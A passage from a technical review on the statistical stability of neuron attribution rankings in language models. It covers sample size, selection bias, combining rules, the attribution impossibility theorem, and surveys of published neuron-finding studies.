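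Selection also inflates the scores of the top-ranked neurons, because a neuron is more likely to reach the top when its error is positive. In the example with 100 inputs, the highest-scoring neuron with no effect would have an average of about 0.0047, but its expected average on 100 new prompts would be zero. Scoring the selected neurons again on new prompts therefore gives an unbiased estimate of their effects, although it can't recover neurons that the first ranking missed.

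Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards the overall average. If true scores vary between neurons as much as the noise does, the best estimate is halfway between a neuron's measured score and that average. Shrinkage changes the ranking only if noisier neurons shrink more, because shrinking every score by the same fraction keeps the order the same.

### Stable leaders and an unstable cut-off

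Neurons at the very top of a list usually have more stable ranks than those near the cut-off. Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the variability of rankings*, explain that extreme values tend to lie far apart, while less extreme values crowd together, so a small error moves a less extreme value past many others. They ranked universities by the number of papers published in *Nature*. One year of data was enough to be reasonably sure that Harvard came first. With 15 years of data, they could also be confident about the top four, but lower ranks were still uncertain.

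Hall and Miller also worked out how many of the top-ranked items will have exactly the right rank. If the true scores have light tails, as in a normal distribution, this number grows at about the fourth root of N, so doubling it takes roughly 16 times as many inputs. The number hardly depends on how many items are ranked. If the scores have heavy tails, with a few items far ahead of the rest, more of the top-ranked items have the right rank. Ranking by medians instead of means gives similar results.

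A top-k set is easier to get right than an exact order, because swaps within the set do not matter. A swap across the cut-off still changes the set, even when the two scores are nearly equal. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) proposes returning more than k items when the scores are too close to separate. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) gives each item a confidence interval for its rank. Either approach would show which neurons are only narrowly in or out of the set.

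Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, model how noise affects the overlap between the measured top-k list and the true one. They compare this overlap with the share of all pairs that the measured ranking puts in the right order. When the true scores and the noise are both normal, that share is

1/2 + arctan(r)/π

where r is the standard deviation of the true scores divided by the standard error. With r = 1, the ranking gets 75% of pairs right, but in the same model the measured top 1% contains only about 27% of the true top 1%. With r = 3, which takes nine times as many inputs, it gets 90% of pairs right and finds about two-thirds of the true top 1%.

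Geneticists also rank thousands of candidates from limited samples, and they have faced this problem for longer. Zuk and colleagues estimated that a study would need about 1,000 patients for its list of genes linked to cancer outcomes to share half its members with the true list. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (Kim, 2009) tested the effect of sample size using 1,372 breast cancer samples. Two top-100 lists, each based on 100 samples, overlapped by 1.33% on average. With 600 samples each, the overlap was 16.56%. The second figure is probably too high, since two random draws of 600 from 1,372 would have about 262 samples in common.

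The predictions agreed with far fewer samples than the gene lists did. Classifiers built from different sets of 100 samples predicted the same outcome for 83% of patients, and those built from sets of 300 did so for about 95%. Kim points out that many genes are active together, so different lists can contain much the same information. These numbers do not transfer to neurons, whose scores may be more or less noisy than gene measurements. But Eswar and colleagues found something similar in a language model, where largely different sets of rows each produced refusals.

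### Overlap expected by chance

Two random sets of k neurons from a total of n share k²/n neurons on average, or a fraction k/n of each set. If the shared fraction is f, the Jaccard index is f/(2 − f). For Llama 3.1 8B the values are:

| Size of each set | Neurons shared by chance | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 1% (4,588 neurons) | 46 | 0.005 |
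| 10% (45,875 neurons) | 4,588 | 0.053 |

An overlap far above these values shows that two rankings have something in common, but what they share may have little to do with the behaviour. If both top-100 sets come entirely from the same four layers, which contain 57,344 neurons, the overlap expected by chance is eight times what it would be across all layers. Neurons that score highly on almost any text raise the overlap further. Comparing against a ranking for an unrelated behaviour is therefore a stricter test than comparing against random sets.

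### Skewed scores

The standard error is less informative when a few prompts produce most of a neuron's total score. Suppose neuron A scores 1 on 2% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while neuron B scores 0.015 on every prompt. A has the higher true average, 0.02, but its standard deviation is 0.14 and its CV is 7. With 50 inputs, there is a 36% chance that none of them activates A, in which case A's average is zero and B ranks higher. With 300 inputs, B still ranks higher 28% of the time.

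Méloux and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with robust statistics, which are less sensitive to extreme scores. The median of A's scores is 0, so ranking by the median puts B first almost every time. So does a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 5% of scores. Both make the ranking more stable by ignoring the prompts on which A matters. This is reasonable for finding neurons that contribute on a typical prompt, but harmful if the rare prompts are the interesting ones. It also gives up completeness, because medians and trimmed means of complete scores, unlike ordinary means, generally do not add up to the average change in output.

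A lower confidence bound is the mean minus a multiple of its standard error. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by such a bound, using a score that needs only forward passes. With 100 inputs, A's one-sided 95% bound is typically about 0.02 − 1.645 × 0.014 = −0.003, well below B's 0.015. The subtracted term shrinks as N grows, and A overtakes B at about 2,100 inputs. Ranking by a lower bound therefore favours consistent neurons when N is small and approaches ranking by the mean as N grows.

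### Sampling error and bias

Bias is the difference between a score's long-run average and the quantity the researcher wants. Together with sampling error, it gives the expected squared error of an average:

σ²/N + bias²

With σ = 0.010 and a bias of 0.002, the standard error equals the bias at 25 inputs. At 2,500 inputs the standard error has fallen to 0.0002 but the bias is still 0.002, so the confidence interval is narrow and centred on the wrong value.

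Bias can come from too few integration steps, an unsuitable baseline or prompts that do not represent the behaviour. It changes a ranking only if it affects some neurons more than others, since adding the same amount to every score does not change their order. A bootstrap cannot detect bias because every resample has the same bias.

Adding inputs also cannot make one model's ranking hold for another model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a loan model retrained 20 times with different random seeds. SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, could rank income first in about half the versions and the debt-to-income ratio first in the other half.

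### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what anyone can learn from IG scores, even with perfect calculation and unlimited data. They consider someone who wants to know how a model's output changes when one feature moves a short distance from its current value. This person must use only the attribution scores to choose between two hypotheses, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it.

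The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP both qualify. There are two further assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values that the person is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

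Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by the worst case over all models that fit each hypothesis. Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of accepting the second when it is true. Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a total of 1. By the theorem, no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a total above 1.

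The proof constructs two models with the same score and opposite behaviour. A case with one neuron shows the idea. Let its activation be 1 and its baseline 0, and join these points with straight lines:

| Activation | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at activation 1 minus the output at activation 0, which is 0.5 in both models. Yet raising the activation from 1.0 to 1.2 raises model A's output and lowers model B's. If the activation were 1 on every prompt, the average score over a million prompts would still be 0.5 for both.

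This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that IG fails on any particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. They proved that, for a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show which direction of change raises the output and whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

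The limit does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable. Another option is to change the feature and run the model again, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend even though it takes more computation. In one of their examples, testing whether a model is sensitive to any of 10 features takes roughly 20,000 runs.

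The argument also applies to neurons if we treat the part of the network after a layer as the model and the layer's activations as its features. IG along a straight path for the whole layer is then complete and linear. The later layers of a transformer are probably flexible enough to satisfy the richness assumption, although the proof concerns a whole class of functions and a researcher studies only one. The theorem doesn't cover IG-inputs because its scores need not be complete, but that doesn't make IG-inputs more reliable.

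How much the theorem matters depends on what the researcher plans to do with the neuron. The theorem covers slight increases in a neuron's activation, so a positive IG score does not guarantee that amplifying the neuron will strengthen the behaviour. It does not cover ablation to the baseline, because it applies only when the baseline lies outside the range in question. An exact IG score predicts the effect of ablation if only that neuron moves along the path, but not necessarily if the whole layer does, as the two-neuron example showed.

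## How many inputs published studies use

For one pair of neurons, the sample-size formula gave estimates from about 20 to 320 inputs. Published studies use from about nine to about a thousand, and their authors seldom explain the number. Seven papers from 2021 to 2026 show this range. Five use IG, and two use scores that take less compute because they need only one gradient per input.

### The original procedure

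Later work borrows heavily from the procedure that Dai and colleagues designed in 2021 to find the neurons that express a single fact in BERT. Their prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several phrasings for each type of fact, such as "[X] is a member of [Y]". Dai and colleagues discarded types with fewer than four phrasings. That left 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, or about nine prompts per fact. They then took four steps:

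1. Score every neuron on each prompt by IG.
2. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score on that prompt.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass this threshold on more than 70% of the fact's prompts.
4. For each type of fact, raise or lower the 70% in steps of five percentage points until the average fact has between two and five neurons.

The third step assumes that the neurons that express a fact are the same for every phrasing of it, while neurons that respond to particular words or grammar vary with the phrasing.

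The procedure found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, but its fourth step forces this number to be between two and five, so the average does not show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same type shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different types shared only 0.09. When Dai and colleagues used plain activation as the score and tuned it to select a similar number of neurons, facts of different types shared 1.92, so activation often selected neurons that had little to do with the particular fact.

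The nine prompts for a fact all have the same subject and the same answer, so nine may be enough for one fact but far too few for a behaviour that covers many subjects.

### Later studies

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for neurons that help a model choose true answers over false ones. They studied six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to tempt models into false answers. Each prompt offers one true and one false answer, labelled A and B. A neuron's score is its IG score for the probability of the right letter minus its IG score for the probability of the wrong one.

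The researchers selected neurons on half of the questions and used the other half to test whether each neuron's average score was above zero. They dropped questions that the model got wrong. They do not report how many were left, but the models' accuracies of 51% to 66% imply roughly 200 to 260 questions for selection. To be selected, a neuron had to score above a threshold on at least 40% of these questions. The researchers set the threshold by hand for each model, at between 1% and 25% of the highest score, adjusting it until silencing the selected neurons clearly lowered accuracy but left the model able to follow instructions.

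Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked in *One Risk Down, Another Up* why training a model against one risk, such as privacy leaks, can make another risk worse. For each risk, they scored neurons on 200 prompts, using the probability of a token that signals the risk, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request. They ranked neurons by the absolute value of the combined score. To choose a cut-off, they enlarged the set in steps of 0.1% of all neurons and stopped when the next five steps would add at most 1% to the effect of intervening on it. They then kept only the neurons selected for both risks.

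Two studies used far fewer inputs. In one of them, *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), Ali, Katz and colleagues used 10 questions to find neurons that produce confident answers through shortcuts specific to one dataset, then removed those neurons to improve accuracy. Their metric is the logit of the model's top-ranked token, so they could score neurons without knowing the correct answers. They tried removing the top-scoring 5% to 40% of neurons in each layer, and chose the layer and percentage that worked best on the same 10 questions.

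*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used five multiple-choice examples per task, each repeated with the answer options in three different orders. Its method, NeuronLLM, selects 100 neurons that help with the task and 100 that hinder it. Shuffling the options guards against lucky guesses, but it adds less information than new examples would. If a neuron's scores on the three versions have a correlation of 0.5, the 15 prompts provide about as much information as 7.5 independent ones.

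The two remaining studies avoided computing IG's repeated gradients. Onami and colleagues chose gradient × activation because IG needs several passes per example, which takes a lot of compute in models of up to 20 billion parameters. For each of seven benchmarks, they averaged scores over the training split but did not report its size.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two contrasting prompts by a single gradient. The study compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Most tasks had about 1,000 pairs of prompts, but a task on words such as "any" had 304. The researchers then dropped pairs in which the model answered either prompt wrongly.

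They found that the top neurons for two tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, had an average Jaccard index of 0.129, compared with 0.030 for tasks in different domains. Sampling noise lowers both figures. Measuring the overlap between rankings from two halves of the same task's pairs would show how high the index can go at that sample size.

| Study and behaviour | Models | Score | Baseline | Inputs (N) | Steps (m) | Rule for combining inputs | Neurons selected | N varied in main text? |
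|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues: single facts | BERT | IG | Zero | About 9 prompts per fact | 20 | Share of prompts above a threshold | 2 to 5 per fact on average | No |
| Li, Cao and colleagues: truthful answers | Six, 3B to 13B | IG, right minus wrong answer | Not stated | Roughly 200 to 260 questions (inferred) | 20 | Share of questions above a threshold | 35 to 655, including attention units | No |
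| Ali and colleagues: dataset shortcuts | Four, 7B to 8B | IG on the gate projection | Zero | 10 questions | Not stated | Mean | 5% to 40% of one layer | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues: safety, fairness and privacy risks | Three, 1B to 8B | IG | Zero | 200 prompts per risk | 20 | Combined score, then absolute value | 656 to 5,964 per risk | No |
| Li, Pang and colleagues: four language tasks | Three, 7B to 13B | IG | Zero | 5 examples in 3 versions | 16 | Sum, after dropping neurons with conflicting roles | 100 helpful and 100 harmful | No |
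| Onami and colleagues: law and other subjects | Seven, 4B to 20B | Gradient × activation | Zero | Not stated | None | Mean | 1,305 to 9,338, including attention units | No |
| Han and colleagues: 46 tasks | Six, 24B to 123B | Attribution patching | Contrasting prompt | About 1,000 pairs for most tasks | None | Sum | 1,311 to 2,523 per task | No |

The 300 pairs per sentence type in the grammar study by Arora and colleagues fall between the extremes.

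### What the combining rules do

The same scores can lead to different sets of neurons under different rules. Suppose three neurons have these scores on ten prompts:

| Neuron | Scores | Mean | Share of prompts above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 once, 0.1 nine times | 1.00 | 10% |
| B | 0.8 every time | 0.80 | 100% |
| C | 1.2 nine times, 0 once | 1.08 | 90% |

Neurons C and A have the highest means. Requiring a score above 0.5 on more than 70% of prompts keeps B and C. Taking the intersection, which requires a score above 0.5 on every prompt, keeps only B.

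A single prompt can determine a neuron's mean when N is small. Without the score of 9.1, neuron A's mean would be 0.1. Adding inputs reduces this effect. A sum gives the same ranking as a mean if every neuron is scored on the same inputs.

The share rule limits the influence of any one prompt, because a score of 9.1 counts no more than a score of 0.6. It can still select or reject the wrong neurons by chance. With nine prompts, a neuron must pass on at least seven to exceed 70%. If prompts are independent, a neuron that would pass on 90% of all possible prompts has a 95% chance of selection, and one that would pass on 50% has a 9% chance. With 50 prompts, these chances become almost 100% and about 0.1%. Neurons whose true share is close to 70% need many more prompts to classify reliably.

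Thresholds like the one Dai and colleagues use also depend on the top neuron's score. If the highest score on a prompt is 1.0, a neuron that scores 0.4 passes the 20% threshold. If the highest score is 3.0, a neuron with the same score of 0.4 fails.

An intersection across prompts keeps fewer neurons as N grows, until only those that never fail are left. A neuron that passes on 90% of prompts has a 39% chance of passing on all of nine, but only a 0.5% chance of passing on all of 50. None of the seven studies uses a pure intersection, which is equivalent to the share rule with a required share of 100%.

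The NeuronLLM rule has a similar problem. Li, Pang and colleagues list the 5,000 highest-scoring and 5,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each example, then drop any neuron that appears among the highest for one example and the lowest for another. If a neuron is usually among the highest but has a 2% chance of being among the lowest on any example, it has a 90% chance of staying in the set with five examples but only a 13% chance with 100. Increasing N under this rule therefore changes the standard for selecting neurons as well as the precision of the measurement.

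Li, Pang and colleagues also compared counting with summing on similar scores and found neither rule consistently better. Silencing 100 neurons chosen by summing did more damage than silencing 100 chosen by counting on Llama 2 7B, but less on Baichuan 2 7B.

Errors accumulate when a study intersects the rankings for several behaviours. If the two rankings in a study like that of Meng and colleagues each included 80% of the right neurons, with independent errors, their intersection would include only 64% of the neurons that belong in both. With seven rankings, it would include 21%. Onami and colleagues found 2,055 units in the top 0.5% for all seven of their benchmarks in Llama 3.1 8B, but none in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Noise could have hidden some shared units in GPT-OSS-20B, though the two models may also actually differ.

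### Reasons given for N

Most of the reasons given for the number of inputs are practical. The number of available phrasings limited Dai and colleagues, and the size of TruthfulQA limited Li, Cao and colleagues. Li, Pang and colleagues cite earlier work for how they built their small datasets. Meng and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Onami and colleagues give no reason in their main text.

Researchers test different numbers of neurons much more often than different numbers of inputs. Li, Pang and colleagues tried sets of 10 to 500 neurons, Onami and colleagues tried the top 0.3%, 0.5% and 1%, and Han and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%. Meng and colleagues bootstrapped over prompts, but only to judge the effects of changing neurons they had already selected. They ranked the neurons using a single set of 200 prompts.

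Computing time is a weak reason to use very small samples with models of this size. Ali and colleagues needed 4.68 seconds per question to score every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. At that speed, 10 questions would take about 47 seconds and 200 would take about 16 minutes.

These papers show how many inputs studies customarily use, but not that this number is enough. A large effect from silencing the chosen neurons doesn't show that either, because a different list might have worked equally well. Seven selected papers also cannot show how common each practice is across the field.

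### The one study that varied N

Ali and colleagues first compared 5, 10 and 20 questions on Llama 2 7B Chat. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, accuracy was 70.5% without pruning, and 76.7%, 78.1% and 76.2% after pruning with 5, 10 and 20 questions respectively. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, 10 questions also did best, but beat 20 by only about six of the 872 test sentences.

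A second test repeated the procedure with five random draws of questions, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and BoolQ:

| Questions used | Mean accuracy after pruning | Standard deviation across draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.93% | 0.65 points |
| 50 | 82.57% | 0.05 points |
| 100 | 82.43% | 0.02 points |

Ali and colleagues conclude that 10 questions are enough. That is reasonable if the aim is higher accuracy, since using more questions did not raise the mean. But the spread fell 13-fold between 10 and 50 questions, compared with the roughly 2.2-fold fall predicted by the square-root rule for averages. One likely reason is that the same questions also determine which layer to prune and by how much. Ten questions allow only 11 possible accuracy values for at least 256 combinations of layer and percentage, so ties are common, and different draws of questions may lead to different layers.

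Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the ranking is stable. In the same model, removing anywhere from 10% (1,434) to 35% (5,018) of a layer's neurons gave BoolQ accuracies between 80.8% and 82.3%. If the smallest and largest of these sets came from the same layer and ranking, their Jaccard index would be 0.29. Similar accuracies from different draws of questions therefore do not show that the draws selected the same neurons.

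The kind of question mattered more than the number of questions. Using only questions the model had answered correctly gave 85.3% on BoolQ, while using only those it had answered wrongly gave 79.8%. This 5.4-point gap is about ten times the difference between using 10 questions and using 100.

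## Whether single inputs agree on the important neurons

An average over many prompts can hide large differences in which neurons matter for each prompt. To measure this, researchers rank the neurons separately for each input and compare the rankings. Two 2026 studies that did this on a useful scale found that single inputs share few of their top neurons. In other experiments, single inputs shared many top neurons, but those neurons had little to do with the particular question.

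### Six captured loops

Two of Google's Gemma 4 models, E4B and 31B, sometimes start repeating themselves when they list things such as the episodes of a TV series. Lazaridis and colleagues originally ranked each model's neurons using a single looping answer, so they also checked whether other loops would have given the same ranking.

They began with answers that a repetition detector had flagged, and reproduced each loop in a second software library that can compute gradients. They then scored every neuron in one layer by gradient × activation, using the log probability of the token that the loop repeats as the metric, and summed each neuron's scores over token positions. They fixed this procedure before computing any scores.

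Each model contributed six loops. Lazaridis and colleagues had planned eight for 31B, but two loops on a prompt about the 88 constellations did not recur in the second library. They dropped these two before scoring anything, so the stability of the rankings could not have influenced the choice.

| Model | Loops compared | Mean Spearman correlation | Mean top-100 overlap | Shared fraction expected by chance |
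|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | Same prompt | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.010 |
| E4B | Different prompts | 0.007 | 0.081 | 0.010 |
| 31B | Same prompt | 0.122 | 0.205 | 0.005 |
| 31B | Different prompts | 0.138 | 0.198 | 0.005 |

The chance values follow from the layer's width, which is 10,240 neurons in E4B and about 21,500 in 31B. Lazaridis and colleagues do not specify whether "overlap" is the shared fraction or the Jaccard index. If it is the shared fraction, two loops from the same prompt share about 10 of their top 100 neurons in E4B and about 20 in 31B. If it is the Jaccard index, they share about 18 in E4B and 34 in 31B. Either way, every overlap in the table is at least eight times the chance value, but most of one loop's top 100 neurons are not in another's. The Spearman correlations are even lower, probably because most neurons in the layer hardly affect the loop, so their order is close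 to arbitrary.

Two loops from the same prompt have different random seeds, so the generated text differs and the repeated token may differ too. That could explain why changing the prompt made almost no difference in 31B. The comparison is also small. E4B looped in only six of its 64 test answers with reasoning switched on, four about the series *Firefly* and two about constellations. If the comparison used those six loops, the E4B averages come from seven same-prompt pairs and eight different-prompt pairs.

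The choice of layer was no more stable. Lazaridis and colleagues ablated each layer in turn on every loop, and the layer with the strongest effect was never the one they had originally chosen to edit. Because of this instability, they use attribution only to propose candidates. Two smaller models from other companies gave similar results, with mean Spearman correlations of 0.024 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.004 for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking.

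Removing only the neurons shared by two prompts' top lists did not reduce looping much either. In 31B, the top-200 lists for *Firefly* and *The Wire* shared 33 neurons, compared with about two expected by chance. Removing sets of shared neurons left 9 to 11 loops in 64 answers, down from 13 before any edit. Removing the top 1,000 neurons for *The Wire* alone left four loops. The difference may be partly due to the number of neurons removed, since the shared sets contained at most 33.

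### Neurons that recur across examples

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared far more inputs. They ran five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. Their main score was EAP-IG with five integration steps, which is the same as the IG-inputs formula when applied to neurons.

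They first listed the top 10% of neurons for each example. The task's circuit consisted of every neuron that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 lists. To measure consistency, they calculated the fraction of each example's list that belonged to the circuit and averaged it over the examples. They called this average reuse.

The median reuse for neurons was 3.9%, so about 96% of a typical example's list consisted of neurons that appeared in fewer than half of the lists. Requiring a neuron to appear in 85% of lists reduced reuse to practically zero. Repeating the analysis with whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units raised median reuse to 88.6%.

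A reuse of 3.9% shows that few neurons are important on most examples, but two examples can still share much more than 3.9% of their important neurons. Suppose a quarter of all neurons each appear in 40% of the lists, and the rest never appear. Each list then contains 10% of all neurons, and any two lists share about 40% of their members, but reuse is zero because no neuron reaches the 50% threshold.

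Shorter lists can be more consistent. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, reuse was about 4% with the top 10% of neurons, and the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report imply at least 7% with the top 1%. This fits the statistical prediction that the highest-ranked neurons are more stable than those near the cut-off.

Ablating the few recurring neurons still lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of random neurons, by an average of 49% of the model's original accuracy.

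### Agreement on the wrong thing

Whole heads and blocks had high reuse, but the same ones also recurred across unrelated tasks, which weakens the case for preferring them. In the two Gemma 2 models, the circuits of any two tasks had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00 under EAP-IG. For neurons, the index was at most 0.19 in any model, except between two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, where it was 0.35 to 0.56.

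The Gemma 2 figure is partly due to the model's small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 units, and nearly all of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, and any two sets of 24 chosen from 26 must share at least 22. This gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85, whatever the tasks are.

Ablation also showed that circuits of heads and blocks lack specificity. Li and Subramani compared how much a task's accuracy fell when they ablated its own circuit with how much it fell, on average, when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. With heads and blocks, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. That difference is better evidence that neuron circuits are task-specific than the low overlap between them, because noise alone can produce low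 overlap.

Single neurons can also be generic. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reran the IG method of Dai and colleagues on 20 factual prompts, in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Pairs of top-20 lists therefore shared at least five neurons on average, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. The paper argues that these neurons route information rather than store facts, since a neuron that stored one fact should not score highly for all the others.

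Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found an even clearer case in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The same neuron had the strongest ablation effect on all ten of the two-option questions the model answered about capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero cut the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. A typical activation was about 2.5 in size and varied by about 0.12.

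IG with a zero baseline would tend to rank such neurons highly. With another capital question as the baseline, the distance from baseline to input would be about a twentieth as large, and the IG score would shrink with it if the gradients were similar. High agreement between inputs is therefore most informative when the baseline is a contrasting prompt, or when an unrelated task gives a clearly different ranking.

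### Why inputs disagree

Inputs can disagree because they are worded differently. A neuron that responds to a particular phrase will score highly only on prompts that contain it. Averaging over many phrasings lowers its score, and the share rule of Dai and colleagues, which *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) also applies, filters such neurons out. Neither averaging nor the share rule works if all the prompts follow one template.

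An input's wording may matter less than its content. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that need two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is, three small models usually gave that intermediate answer, "Simba", instead of "Scar". Yavuz tested every subset of the 12 neurons, and the subsets' effects on rephrased questions had a median Spearman correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with their effects on the original. On questions about other facts, the same neurons had at most about a tenth of their original effect. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons on one phrasing and kept them fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new ranking on a rephrased question would pick the same ones. For larger units, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral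 Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of the attention heads it links to a task are the same whether the prompt gives instructions or examples.

**Token position.** Suppose a neuron responds to a person's name and scores 0.9 wherever the name appears. If the name is the fifth token in one prompt and the seventh in another, rankings that treat positions separately will show no agreement. Averaging the two prompts position by position gives 0.45 at each of those positions, and adding prompts with the name elsewhere lowers the averages further. Summing each prompt's scores over positions before averaging solves this, but gives long prompts more weight.

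**Redundant neurons.** If several neurons can do the same job, small differences between prompts can change which one scores highest. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate sets of neurons that hold the same fact, so the model needs only one set to be active. Yavuz took the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the answer and looked for non-overlapping sets of neurons that could each change it. Such sets existed for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B.

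Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found similar redundancy in the connections between heads and blocks. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that only requires copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits differed with the frequency of the words in the prompts, and even between repeated extractions with words of the same frequency, but connections found with one group of words generally worked for the others too. Averaging over many inputs can settle the order of redundant neurons if one scores slightly higher on average, but it cannot show that the others would have done equally well.

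Sometimes a model uses different mechanisms for two inputs. In one standard test, the model finishes a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into groups by the order of the names. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, then ranked the connections in Gemma 2 2B for each type. When grouped at a Spearman correlation of 0.6 or more between their rankings, the types formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

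Averaging scores over prompts that use two different mechanisms produces a stable ranking that may fit neither mechanism. Suppose neuron A scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, neuron B does the opposite, and neuron C scores 0.6 on all of them. C has the highest average but is not the top neuron on any prompt. Ranking the neurons separately for each group of prompts avoids this problem. Different rankings alone are weak evidence of different mechanisms, as the copying task showed, so researchers also need to test each group's neurons on the other group's prompts.

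The units that all inputs share can also have little effect on the model's answer. On the test with two names, Li and Subramani scored the features of sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from example to example. Averaging scores over examples would therefore favour the features that represent the template.

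**Noise in the gradient.** Small changes in the text can alter the gradient sharply, although for a fixed model and text it is deterministic apart from rounding. The metric in the loop study may have made this sensitivity worse. When a token's probability is p, a small rise in its logit raises its log probability by 1 − p times as much. In one loop that Lazaridis and colleagues examined in a smaller Gemma 4 model, p was 0.99997, so this factor was 0.00003. Where p is 0.9, the factor is 0.1, more than 3,000 times as large. If the loops in E4B and 31B were similar, a few uncertain positions could have determined most of each ranking. Rounding may also have added noise, since Lazaridis and colleagues computed in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that Yavuz found too coarse for measuring the effects of single neurons.

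Averaging the gradient along a path reduces some of this sensitivity but does not guarantee that inputs will agree on the important neurons. Li and Subramani found low reuse with both EAP-IG (3.9%) and relevance patching (4.5%), which uses a single modified gradient.

Noise that is independent from one input to the next is the cause that averaging removes best. If the scores from two single inputs have a correlation of r, the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to judge the reliability of tests, predicts the correlation between two averages over N separate inputs each:

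r_N = N × r/(1 + (N − 1) × r)

For E4B loops from the same prompt, r is about 0.056, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.37 between averages over 10 loops and 0.86 between averages over 100. For loops from different prompts, r is 0.007, and the predicted correlation is only 0.41 even with 100 loops. These figures are rough because the formula applies to scores, not ranks. The 0.007 may also really be zero, in which case averaging more loops would not help. The formula assumes that all the inputs come from one population, so it predicts how soon a ranking will settle, but not whether it will settle on neurons that are specific to the behaviour.

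## What happens when the set of inputs is enlarged or redrawn

If averaging over inputs works as the formulas predict, a ranking should become stable as N grows. Researchers can check this by redrawing a dataset of the same size and seeing whether the same units rank highest, or by enlarging the dataset and seeing when the ranking stops changing. The main published checks cover connections between components, a neuron score that uses no gradients, and neurons in audio models. None of them measures how the top-k neurons in an IG ranking change with N.

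### Redrawing the dataset

Méloux and colleagues ran the most thorough test of redrawing the set of inputs. They used EAP-IG to score edges (the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were the sentence test with two names, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year.

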